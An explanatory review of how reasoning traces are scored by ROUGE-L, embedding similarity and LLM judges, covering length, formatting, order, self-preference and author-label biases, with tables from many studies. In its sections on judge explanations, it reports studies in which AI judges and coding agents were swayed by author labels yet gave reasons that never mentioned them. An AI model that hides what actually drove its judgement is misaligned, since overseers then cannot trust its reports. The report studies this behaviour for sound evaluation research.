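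The choice of labels also changes how good the detectors appear. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random false answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, where 0.5 is chance. For Mistral on NQ-Open, a detector based on perplexity (how improbable the model's words were, given the probabilities it assigned them) had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, but that divides the difference by the lower figure; relative to 0.852, the drop is 31%. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, the same method's average AUROC over three datasets rose slightly with the judge's labels, from 0.715 to 0.725.

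A simple "detector" counts only words or tokens and rates longer answers as more likely to be false. On the same Mistral answers, its AUROC was 0.934 with ROUGE-L labels, higher than that of any of the six real detectors, but only 0.634 with the judge's labels. Most of its apparent success came from ROUGE-L labelling long answers as false.

Length still had some predictive value, because false answers tended to be longer. When the prompts included examples and the judge supplied the labels, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral. The best detector, which measures how much the meaning varies between samples, reached 0.732.

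Repeating text produced a similar distortion. AUROC was 0.852 with one copy of each Mistral answer to the NQ-Open questions and 0.964 after four repetitions. Repetition didn't change the facts in the answers, but it can lower their scores. A correct five-word answer to a one-word reference scores 0.33, just above the cut-off, and 0.18 when repeated once.

The same arithmetic applies to reasoning traces. With a cut-off of 0.3, a candidate more than about 5.7 times as long as its reference must fail, whatever it contains, so any trace over about 850 words would fail against a 150-word textbook solution. The finding that false answers are longer is less likely to carry over unchanged. Hard problems need longer traces and also produce more mistakes, so length could predict errors across a dataset but not which of two traces for the same problem is better.

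### Markdown, LaTeX and numbered steps

Soumik tested formatting with 50 pairs of answers that had the same content, one in markdown (headings, lists and bold text) and one in plain prose. The judges saw each pair in both orders. As in the padding test, a score of 0 means no preference, and +1 means the judge always chose markdown. Two people also chose between the versions in 30 of the pairs.

| Judge | All topics | Maths | Creative writing | Markdown chosen in the 30 pairs |
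|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |
| Two people | – | – | – | 57% |

Formatting affected most of these judges much more than length did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for maths, the topic closest to reasoning traces, though there were only ten maths questions. Some preference for markdown could be legitimate, since it may well make a calculation easier to follow. The human choices suggest that most of the judges preferred markdown more strongly than readers would, but this evidence is weak because one of the two people was Soumik and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

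The step-by-step prompt reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. But the same prompt had moved Claude towards longer answers, so a researcher who fixes one bias should recheck the others.

Formatting can also separate right from wrong answers by accident. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) found this flaw in the maths problems of RewardBench, a popular test of reward models. Every correct solution gave the final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one gave it under a markdown heading. Swapping the two formats reduced ranking accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the original accuracy had evidently come from recognising the box. The same could happen in any test that takes its good traces from one source and its bad traces from another.

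The evidence that mathematical notation raises judges' scores is weaker. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, reports that the correlation between a proof's LaTeX density and its score was 0.169 when Qwen 2.5 Max was the judge, 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick and −0.036 for GPT-5.2 Pro. The first two correlations are statistically significant, but each explains less than 3% of the variance in scores. Careful proofs may also contain more notation, so even this small correlation may not reflect bias.

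*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measured judges' preference for an answer with a markdown bullet in front of it and notes that the result depends on the answer's length. A preference measured on one-line answers may therefore not apply to a long trace.

We can calculate the effect of formatting on ROUGE-L without running an experiment. The examples below again use the 12-word trace "Tom has 3 apples and buys 4 more so 3 + 4 = 7" as the reference, with the standard tokenizer. All the candidates are correct.

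| Change to the candidate | Words | LCS | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text or new line breaks | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| The 7 in a LaTeX box (`\boxed{7}`) | 13 | 12 | 0.96 |
| Two lines numbered "1." and "2." | 14 | 12 | 0.92 |
| Two lines labelled "Step 1:" and "Step 2:" | 16 | 12 | 0.86 |
| All numbers written as words | 12 | 7 | 0.58 |

Numbering two lines lowers the ROUGE-L score to 0.92, the same score as getting the sum wrong. Bold text has no effect because the tokenizer removes the asterisks. The tokenizer also removes the multiplication sign "×", but it keeps the names of LaTeX commands, so `\times` becomes the word "times". Line breaks don't affect ordinary ROUGE-L, but they can change rougeLsum.

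The effect on semantic coverage is harder to predict. Markdown symbols and LaTeX commands become tokens, and how much they change the vector depends on the embedding model. They also count toward the model's input limit, so a trace with a lot of LaTeX gets cut off earlier in the argument. Exact repetition probably has little effect as long as the text fits within that limit. If the vector is an average over tokens, repeating the text leaves it almost the same. Repeating the whole trace about Tom would lower its ROUGE-L to 0.67 but might hardly change its semantic coverage.

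Scores computed step by step also depend on how a script splits the trace into steps. If it splits at line breaks, a heading such as "Solution" counts as a step. Suppose the two real steps of a trace have similarities of 0.90 and 0.80 to the problem text, and the heading has 0.20. Including the heading lowers the average from 0.85 to 0.63. A script that splits at full stops may also count the "1." of a numbered list as a step.

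### Controlling for length and format

The simplest control is to compare only traces of similar length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes AdapAlpaca, a version of a popular chat benchmark that matches each test answer with a reference answer of similar length. Matching is easy to understand and requires no assumption about how length affects the score. However, traces without a match are discarded, and the remaining ones may be unusual. If one model's traces are longer because it normally checks its result, its shortest traces may be the ones in which it skipped the check.

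Regression keeps all the traces and estimates how much of a difference in scores is associated with length. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) used it to compare the win rates of two groups of answers, adjusting for the logarithm of length and for whether an answer contained markdown. It compared only answers to the same prompt. The adjustment changed the difference in win rates by at most 0.013, so length and markdown explained very little of it.

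However, regressing scores on length can remove real differences in completeness. Suppose complete traces have 200 words and score 0.9, and traces with missing steps have 160 words and score 0.7. A regression can attribute the whole difference of 0.2 to length, which makes the incomplete traces seem just as good. A padding experiment measures the effect of length separately. If adding 40 words of filler to a trace raises its score by 0.02, the researcher can subtract 0.02 from the difference and keep the other 0.18.

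A fixed penalty for length carries a similar risk. Zheng and colleagues warn that it may remove useful steps along with redundant ones. They had a process reward model choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems. Subtracting a length penalty shortened the average chosen solution from 556 to 495 tokens but didn't improve accuracy. Accuracy was 44.8% without the penalty, and with it the paper reports 44.8% in one table and 43.2% in another. Their full method, which also trains a second model to estimate how much of the score comes from wordiness, cut the average to 313 tokens and raised accuracy to 49.2%.

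Fein and colleagues compared reward models' internal activations for wordy and concise versions of the same correct solutions, found the direction that separated them and removed it. This reduced length bias both in models that favoured wordiness and in those that penalised it, with no significant loss of accuracy. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with a judge that is only available through an API.

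Converting all traces to one style before scoring can reduce the effect of formatting. A script can remove headings and list numbers, replace LaTeX commands with plain symbols and write all numbers as digits. This would bring the ROUGE-L score of every candidate in the table about Tom's apples back to 1.00. The script must treat the reference in the same way and keep everything that carries meaning, including the plus and minus signs that the standard tokenizer deletes.

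Having a language model rewrite the trace is more flexible but riskier, because the model may correct a mistake or fill a gap. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, uses rewritten proofs to test graders for bias towards certain styles. The rewriting prompt includes instructions to keep the mathematical content exactly the same and never to fix the proof. Researchers still need to check that the rewritten proofs follow these instructions.

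Normalising the style may also do little if a judge's errors have another cause. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions that a judge had mismarked by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format that preserved the logic. The judge was still wrong by at least two points on 88.9% of them, so its difficulty was mostly with the students' reasoning.

Researchers should also report ROUGE-L precision and recall separately. For example, a 100-word reference might have two candidates with about the same proportions as in Soumik's tests. One contains the whole reference plus 180 words of filler, and the other contains only its first 40 words.

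| Candidate | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete but padded, 280 words | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Truncated, 40 words | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The truncated text has a higher F1 score than the complete one, but lower recall. Neither precision nor recall should replace F1 as the only score, since a model can raise recall by writing more and precision by writing less. Semantic coverage has no equivalent split into precision and recall.

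## Tests of bias in LLM judges

An LLM judge can be swayed by things unrelated to a trace's quality, even when length and formatting are the same. It may favour the trace it reads first, one it wrote itself or one with an impressive name attached. Researchers test for this by keeping the text fixed, changing one irrelevant thing and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Order of presentation

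The order in which an LLM judge reads two traces may affect which one it prefers. Researchers test for this by showing the judge the same pair in both orders. If it picks trace A in one order and trace B in the other, position probably affected its choice.

According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two texts are close in quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on such pairs. Each pair consisted of chatbot answers to one of 100 general questions, and two other LLM judges had given the two answers scores within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. The published figures imply that about 87% of LongCat-Flash-Chat's verdicts and 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed the same when the answers were shown in the opposite order, but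 only 16% of Llama 3.1 8B's did.

Some inconsistency is reasonable here, because a judge forced to choose between equally good answers has to pick one. It becomes a serious problem when a study always puts one model's traces first. Running every comparison in both orders prevents this but requires twice as many judgments. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) counts conflicting verdicts from the two orders as a tie. In *ToolComp* (2025), judges choose between a model's reasoning step and a human correction of it. They score 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, so a judge that always picks whichever step comes first averages 0.5.

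Not every test finds an order effect. *MM-OPERA* (2025) checked its judge's scores for reasoning paths and found no systematic advantage for any position. A judge that grades one trace at a time avoids the problem.

### Preference for the judge's own output

Self-preference is harder to measure than order bias, because a strong model's traces may really be better than the others. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by using tasks with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution in 55% of comparisons. When only one of the two solutions was correct and the model chose its own, it was right about 97% of the time. But when only the other solution was correct, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

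Self-preference is one possible explanation for that 86%. Another is that a model that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. On chat questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average preference of 39.1%, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 43.5% and 22.9 points. Only about half of the earlier results they reproduced remained statistically significant after this correction.

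Yang and colleagues found that the direction of the bias also varies between judges. They measured how often a judge picked its own answer in both presentation orders, and compared this with how often it picked other models' answers of similar quality in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own 31 percentage points more often, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 23 points less often. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no difference. These results depend on the two LLM judges that decided which answers were equally good. Human experts agreed with their classification on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs. If those two judges overrated Claude's answers, Claude would seem biased against itself even if its judgements were accurate.

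Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from a test of self-preference. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each repeatedly chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then graded all the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 1.09 points more than it gave the other selections, but nearly every other judge rated them highly too. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

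This suggests that much of the self-preference in simple comparisons comes from real differences in quality. The experiment deliberately removed style, so it doesn't rule out a preference for a familiar style in reasoning traces.

### Labels for author and date

Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher on average when they were labelled "your own selection" than when they were labelled "another language model", regardless of who had made them. All ten judges showed this bias. GPT-5.5 marked down work labelled as another model's, while Claude Opus 4.7 marked up work labelled as its own. In a second test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

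In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested other labels on 100 pairs of answers to questions from the forum dataset ELI5 and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better text in each pair and gave a short reason. The prompt labelled each text, for example as written by a human expert, generated by an unknown source, or dating from 1950 or 2025. The researchers then swapped the two labels and changed nothing else. The table shows how often the judge chose the first text under each arrangement, for some of the comparisons.

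| Labels | Judge | Texts | Favoured label on first text | Labels swapped | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | GPT-4o | Answers | 72% | 42% | 30 |
| 2025 or 1950 | Gemini | Answers | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| 2025 or 1950 | GPT-4o | Stories | 77% | 61% | 16 |
| 2025 or 1950 | Gemini | Stories | 77% | 73% | 4 |
| Expert or unknown | GPT-4o | Answers | 62% | 44% | 18 |
| Human or LLM | GPT-4o | Stories | 78% | 62% | 16 |
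| Human or LLM | Gemini | Stories | 83% | 61% | 22 |

The other comparisons gave shifts of 3 to 14 points. The shift is a net figure, so a 30-point shift means at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed, and more if some changed in the opposite direction. With so few pairs, the smallest shifts are weak evidence.

Some of these changes may be defensible. An answer about science from 1950 may be out of date, and a judge that can't check a fact might reasonably rely on an expert. That defence doesn't work for the stories, since being written by a human doesn't make a story better. It is also weak for a reasoning trace, where the judge can read the steps itself.

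Labels also influence the judgements of newer models. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents a file with four answers to each question and asked them to pick the best. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the file randomly attributed them to four older models. Both agents favoured answers labelled with the names of stronger models. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) picked the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%, where an unbiased judge would pick each label 25% of the time. Codex (running GPT-5.4) treated those two labels equally on proofs but favoured GPT-4o on chat questions.

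### Why a judge's explanation is weak evidence

In *The Silent Judge*, neither model ever mentioned a label in the reasons it gave, even in the condition where the labels changed at least 30 verdicts. The models wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead. Betley and colleagues likewise found that their agents never mentioned bias or using the labels in what they told the user, in 250 runs per agent on each of two datasets. They didn't check the agents' reasoning traces, which might have mentioned either.

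The answer format partly explains the judges' silence about the cues. Marioriyad and colleagues' prompt asked for the choice first and the reason second, so the judges were explaining a decision they had already written down. Any two texts also differ in some way that a judge can cite. If one answer is shorter and the other more detailed, a judge can justify choosing the first as clearer or the second as more complete.

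A judge's explanation can also be wrong about the text. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models comparing two answers often chose the right one but gave a flawed critique. Researchers can find such mistakes by checking the critique against the text, but they have to change a suspected influence and run the judge again to learn whether it affected the verdict.

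### Majority claims and judges that reason first

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen 3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. The models chose between two answers on RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning tasks. Turning reasoning on raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 79.1% to 89.7% and used 1.82 times as much computation. On the reasoning tasks alone, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 96.1% with 2.45 times the computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead raised average accuracy by only 4.5 points and used about eight times the computation.

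Reasoning wasn't always the best option. On safety tasks, the same model scored 95.3% with a written rubric and 87.7% with reasoning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on the harder chat and safety tasks even with reasoning.

Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts stayed the same after irrelevant changes. For the majority test, they added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the answers. The table shows how consistent the verdicts were without and with reasoning.

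| Change | All tasks, without | All tasks, with | Reasoning tasks, without | Reasoning tasks, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% | 76.4% | 96.4% |
| Majority claim added | 86.6% | 91.8% | 84.5% | 95.5% |
| Author named, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% | 86.5% | 96.6% |
| Author's demographic group added | 87.8% | 93.2% | 84.0% | 95.6% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 89.2% | 93.8% | 84.4% | 96.6% |
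| Worse answer made longer | 73.9% | 83.5% | 88.3% | 95.1% |

Average consistency improved for every change, though not in every category. For example, it fell from 85.7% to 83.7% for naming the author on the harder chat tasks.

The irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about the assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter, serves as a control because it gives no reason to prefer either answer. Without reasoning, this sentence changed 10.8% of verdicts and the majority claim changed 13.4%, so at most a few points seem to come from deference to the majority. On reasoning tasks, the two rates were practically equal. Some verdicts might also have changed with an identical prompt, because the model's word choice was partly random. Reasoning may therefore have made the judge steadier in general, rather than better at resisting each particular bias.

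Results on self-preference are less consistent. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of a reduction after controlling for the judge's uncertainty. Yang and colleagues found that asking for reasoning sometimes slightly increased self-preference. Chae and colleagues set reasoning effort to high wherever the model allowed it, and their judges still responded to the labels.

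The large gain on reasoning tasks may not carry over to grading steps either. In many of those tasks, the judge chooses between a correct and an incorrect solution, so a judge that reasons can solve the problem itself and pick the solution with the matching answer, without checking the steps.

### The pull of a correct final answer

*BiasScope* (2026) defines "fallacy-oversight bias" as judging a text by its conclusion and missing faulty logic in the reasoning that leads to it. When Taşaltı and colleagues planted errors in traces, judges showed signs of this bias, ignoring a changed number in the middle of a trace but often noticing a changed final answer.

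In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 1,001 flawed solutions to maths problems, all with the expected final answer. To create the flaws, they shuffled the steps, removed an essential step, replaced the argument with a circular one, or deleted a necessary fact from the question. Nine models graded each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 means no flaws. A model passed if it graded the solution below 3.

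GPT-5 caught 51.6% of the solutions that had flawed reasoning but right answers. Claude Fable 5 did best, catching 83.4%. The same models lowered the grade of at least 97.4% of solutions with both flawed reasoning and a wrong answer, and gave full marks to at least 90.5% of sound solutions. They could also solve nearly all the original problems. On a subset of easier school problems, 195 adults caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers and 80.3% of those with wrong answers, a much smaller gap than the models had.

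The two groups of flawed solutions differed in more than their answers, because those with wrong answers also contained other kinds of error. A missing step may be easier to overlook than bad arithmetic, and people did little better than chance on missing steps. Sun and colleagues therefore took solutions that had fooled four open models and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. Between 50% and 87% of the verdicts changed. This shows that the answer influences the verdict, but some of the reversals were justified, because a final line that contradicts the steps above it is a real flaw.

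In their reasoning, the graders often solved the problem first and then compared answers, which suggests how the mistake happens. In one case, GPT 6 Astra gave full marks to a circular solution and praised it for an equation it didn't contain. Some judges have also passed replies with no substance, although judges trained against this are less likely to.

How much this matters depends on how often correct answers come with bad reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that mismatches between the answer and the reasoning are extremely rare in competition mathematics. But Gemini 2.5 Pro made those assessments, and a judge that tends to accept reasoning when the answer is correct would miss these cases. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, where people checked the solutions, about 16% of those with correct answers contained a false step.

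### What the remedies can fix

Hiding an answer's author is easy and works well when the judge would otherwise see an explicit label. Betley and colleagues asked their agents to load only the data appropriate for a fair assessment, which removed the bias on chat questions in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. Deleting the names before the judge sees the file is safer still, though the writing style may reveal the author.

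Hiding the final answer is less reliable. *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (2026) removes the final-answer line before the judge grades the reasoning. One reason to do this, which *VERIFY* (2025) suggests, is that a stated answer may make the reasoning seem more complete. But even if no step reveals the answer, a capable judge can work it out and look for steps that lead to it.

Judging each criterion separately can also reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had four strongly self-preferring judges choose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, then took the majority verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%.

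A panel of judges from different companies dilutes self-preference, because each judge favours different traces. If one judge in five overrates its own traces by 10 points, their average score rises by only 2. A panel also reduces random error, but by how much depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. For k judges with equally large errors and a correlation of r between any two of them, the standard deviation of the average error is:

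one judge's standard deviation × √(r + (1 − r) / k)

Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging five judges reduces it to 4.5 if their errors are independent, but only to 7.7 if each pair of judges' errors has a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, averaging 100 judges would reduce it to 7.1.

Averaging the scores of several judges does not remove a bias they all share. In Chae and colleagues' data, the label "another language model" lowered the average score of all ten judges by 0.28 points, so a panel of the ten would have the same bias. Sun and colleagues also used judges from several companies, and all of them did worse when a flawed solution had the right answer. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out that even a model used only for judging may share biases with the models it grades, because their training data overlap.

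When an LLM judge has supplied the reward in training, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends using a judge from another model family for the final evaluation, or a set of human-rated examples held out from training. Human ratings are the better check on the training judge's biases, because another LLM judge may share them.

Human-rated traces can also be used to correct a judge's results. Suppose people have labelled a sample of traces as sound or faulty, and the judge passes 90% of the sound ones and 40% of the faulty ones. If it then passes 75% of a new set, the estimated share of sound traces is:

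(75 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 70%

This corrects the total but doesn't identify the traces the judge got wrong. It also works only if the sample resembles the new set. If all the faulty traces in the sample had wrong answers, the judge might have passed only 5% of them. The same calculation would then give (75 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 82%, which is too high for a new set in which many faulty traces have right answers.

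## Agreement with human ratings

Researchers also use human ratings to test how well a score works on the mistakes that models actually make. They collect traces, have people rate them, compute the automatic score for each trace and correlate the scores with the ratings. Unlike with planted errors, researchers can't be certain what the mistakes in these traces are.

### What the correlation means

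People disagree about the quality of reasoning traces, so the useful baseline for an LLM judge is how well two people's ratings agree. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.65, a judge that correlates with each of them at 0.65 does about as well as another expert would. If the experts' ratings correlated at 0.95, a correlation of 0.65 would be poor for the judge.

Averaging several people's ratings gives a steadier target. The remaining noise still lowers the correlation, and a standard correction estimates by how much:

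corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the average human rating)

An observed correlation of 0.40 with a reliability of 0.64 becomes 0.50.

The correlation also depends on whether researchers compare the scores of single traces or the average scores of whole models. Suppose ten models write six traces each. In both the human ratings and the judge's scores, the variance between models is 2 and the variance among one model's traces is 3. The judge's scores reflect the differences between models perfectly, but among traces by the same model they are unrelated to the human ratings. Across single traces, the correlation is 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.4. Averaging six traces cuts the within-model part of the variance to 3 / 6, or 0.5, so the correlation across model averages is 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 0.8. This judge is no better than chance at picking the better of two traces by the same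 model, which someone who saw only the 0.8 might not realize.

### ROSCOE's human-rated traces

After their planted-error tests, Golovneva and colleagues collected human ratings of 965 traces from five datasets. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and DROP contains reading questions that require counting or arithmetic. ESNLI involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. COSMOS-QA and SemEVAL test common sense about everyday stories. GPT-3 wrote the traces for every dataset except GSM8K, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

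Five expert annotators marked nine kinds of error and rated each trace's overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers used experts because they struggled to get accurate ratings from crowd workers, even when paying more than $30 an hour.

The table shows Somers' D for ROUGE-L against the problem text. It is positive if better traces tend to score higher.

| Dataset | Headline figure | Error type behind it | Traces with that error | D for overall quality |
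|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESNLI | 0.557 | Missing step | 40 of 151 | 0.222 |
| DROP | 0.278 | Factual error | 19 of 210 | 0.131 |
| GSM8K | 0.252 | Missing step | 81 of 200 | 0.176 |
| COSMOS-QA | −0.441 | Grammar | 8 of 195 | 0.011 |
| SemEVAL | −0.478 | Redundant information | 19 of 209 | −0.198 |

Each headline figure is the highest statistically significant value among the nine error types, and some are based on very few traces. Picking the highest of nine values also makes a chance finding more likely. If a score had no relation to any of nine independent error types, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level.

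"Highest" here means most positive, so the headline result can leave out a large negative value. On DROP, D was −0.749 for redundant information, meaning the trace with unnecessary material scored higher in about 87% of pairs, excluding ties. A redundant step often repeats facts from the passage and brings the trace closer to the passage's length, and both effects raise ROUGE-L.

The overall quality rating gives a fairer summary, and ROUGE-L agreed with it only weakly in every case. Embedding similarity to the problem text did no better. With all-mpnet-base-v2, its D for overall quality ranged from 0.059 to 0.191.

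### When there is a reference solution

GSM8K and ESNLI come with human-written explanations, so Golovneva and colleagues could also test the reference-based scores on them. This test is more realistic than their planted-error experiment because the clean traces here were not copies of the reference. The last row of the table shows a step-by-step score, which matches each candidate step to its closest reference step and averages the similarities.

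| Score | GSM8K, overall quality | GSM8K, missing step | ESNLI, missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.591 | 0.730 | 0.628 |
| Semantic coverage, all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.170 | 0.243 | 0.679 |
| Semantic coverage, SimCSE | 0.411 | 0.506 | 0.643 |
| Semantic coverage, SimCSE fine-tuned on planted errors | 0.404 | 0.444 | 0.287 |
| Step-by-step similarity, SimCSE | 0.712 | 0.848 | 0.642 |

On GSM8K, ROUGE-L agreed with human ratings better than every version of semantic coverage did. One likely reason is that numbers make up much of a GSM8K solution, and embeddings don't distinguish well between different numbers. The result probably also depends on the traces being short, because of ROUGE-L's length ceiling.

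Fine-tuning on planted errors slightly lowered the GSM8K values and more than halved the ESNLI value, although it had greatly improved the detection of planted errors without a reference. Comparing traces step by step helped on GSM8K, so embedding the whole trace at once seems to lose information that the annotators cared about.

A score can also fall with one kind of error and rise with another. On ESNLI, ROUGE-L had a D of −0.351 for logical errors, so the 17 traces with such errors tended to score higher than the rest. This may be because longer traces leave out fewer steps but have more places to go wrong.

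### Why a cut-off doesn't carry over

Golovneva and colleagues used their planted errors to check whether a cut-off from one dataset works in another. The typical scores of clean and damaged traces barely overlapped within one dataset but did overlap across datasets, because both the average score and its spread changed. The 0.95 cut-off for repetition therefore worked in EntailmentBank but not in EQASC. Established scores they used for comparison had the same problem.

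Suppose clean traces score 0.97 and faulty ones 0.93 in one dataset, and 0.90 and 0.80 in another. D is 1 in both, but a cut-off of 0.95 would reject every clean trace in the second dataset, and a cut-off of 0.85 would accept every faulty trace in the first. A researcher who needs a cut-off therefore has to set it using rated traces from the same dataset, and preferably from the same model.

### Judges and similarity scores on statistics questions

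*Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff, 2026) compared LLM judges directly with older metrics. Five small models answered 50 statistics questions, and human graders scored each answer from 0 to 5 for correctness, explanation and reasoning. Three of the five models then graded all the answers with the same rubric and a reference solution.

The study used Kendall's tau to measure agreement. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column converts tau for the weighted total into the share of pairs in the same order, which would be 50% by chance.

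| Score | Tau, reasoning | Tau, weighted total | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 judge, fine-tuned | 0.476 | 0.536 | 77% |
| Mistral-Nemo judge, fine-tuned | 0.450 | 0.482 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen judge | 0.210 | 0.298 | 65% |
| BLEU | 0.086 | 0.098 | 55% |
| SBERT similarity | 0.096 | 0.082 | 54% |
| BERTScore | 0.001 | 0.022 | 51% |

SBERT similarity compares sentence embeddings and is the closest of these metrics to semantic coverage. The study didn't include ROUGE-L, but it did include BLEU, which also counts shared words and short phrases. SBERT similarity and BLEU were both barely better than chance, and even the weakest LLM judge did clearly better than either.

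The judges' figures pool answers from all five models, but the Mistral judge's agreement with human ratings doesn't come only from differences between those models. When Nagarkar and colleagues looked at one model's answers at a time, the Mistral judge's tau for the weighted total was between 0.304 and 0.629. The DeepSeek judge was much less reliable, with a tau of only 0.017 on answers from the original Mistral model.

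A single grade from the judge can be badly wrong. In one question, a gambler starts with $50, bets $1 at a time on a fair coin and stops at $0 or $200. The chance of reaching $200 is 0.25. The graded answer treated the money as moving in steps of $50, used an unsuitable method and got about 0.05. The judge had the correct solution in its prompt but gave this answer 3.5 out of 5 on all three criteria and called it "mostly correct". It gave a flawless answer to another question 4.5, only one point more.

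Nagarkar and colleagues report that the human graders mostly agreed, especially on correctness, but sometimes differed considerably. The main text gives no coefficient for their agreement, so it is unclear how reliable a standard the human ratings are. The LLM judges are also small models, far weaker than the best ones available now.

### Do two traces use the same reasoning?

GPT-5.6, a much stronger judge, did less well on a different task. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models reason the same way in different languages. Bilingual annotators compared pairs of traces that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for the same question in English and Chinese, both with the correct answer. They labelled the reasoning in each pair as the same, partially different or substantially different, and GPT-5.6 then judged the pairs with the same rubric.

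The study also has a structural score, which resembles ROSCOE's step-by-step similarity. It uses sentence embeddings to find each step's best match in the other trace, averages the similarities of these matches in each direction and combines the two averages into an F1 score. For comparison, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity of the two whole answers, which is semantic coverage without rescaling.

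In the first round of 60 pairs, the structural score had a rank correlation of 0.419 with the human labels (Spearman's rho). The correlation was 0.235 for the judge and 0.129 for whole-answer similarity, neither significantly different from zero. Some pairs seem to have dropped out of this comparison. For example, the judge matched the human majority in 42.2% of cases, which is 19 out of 45 but not a whole number out of 60. With 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.14 to 0.63 for the structural score and about −0.06 to 0.49 for the judge. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals overlap, so the structural score may not really be better than the judge.

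The evidence against whole-answer similarity is stronger. In the final data, with 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs, the structural score's correlations with human ratings were 0.371 and 0.44, while those of whole-answer similarity were −0.066 and 0.03. The difference was significant in both language pairs. This may be because whole-answer similarity changes little when steps are reordered or missing. In a small check, it was 0.851 for a trace and its direct translation, 0.834 when the translated steps were in reverse order and 0.848 when one was missing. On ROSCOE's scale, all three would be 0.92 or 0.93.

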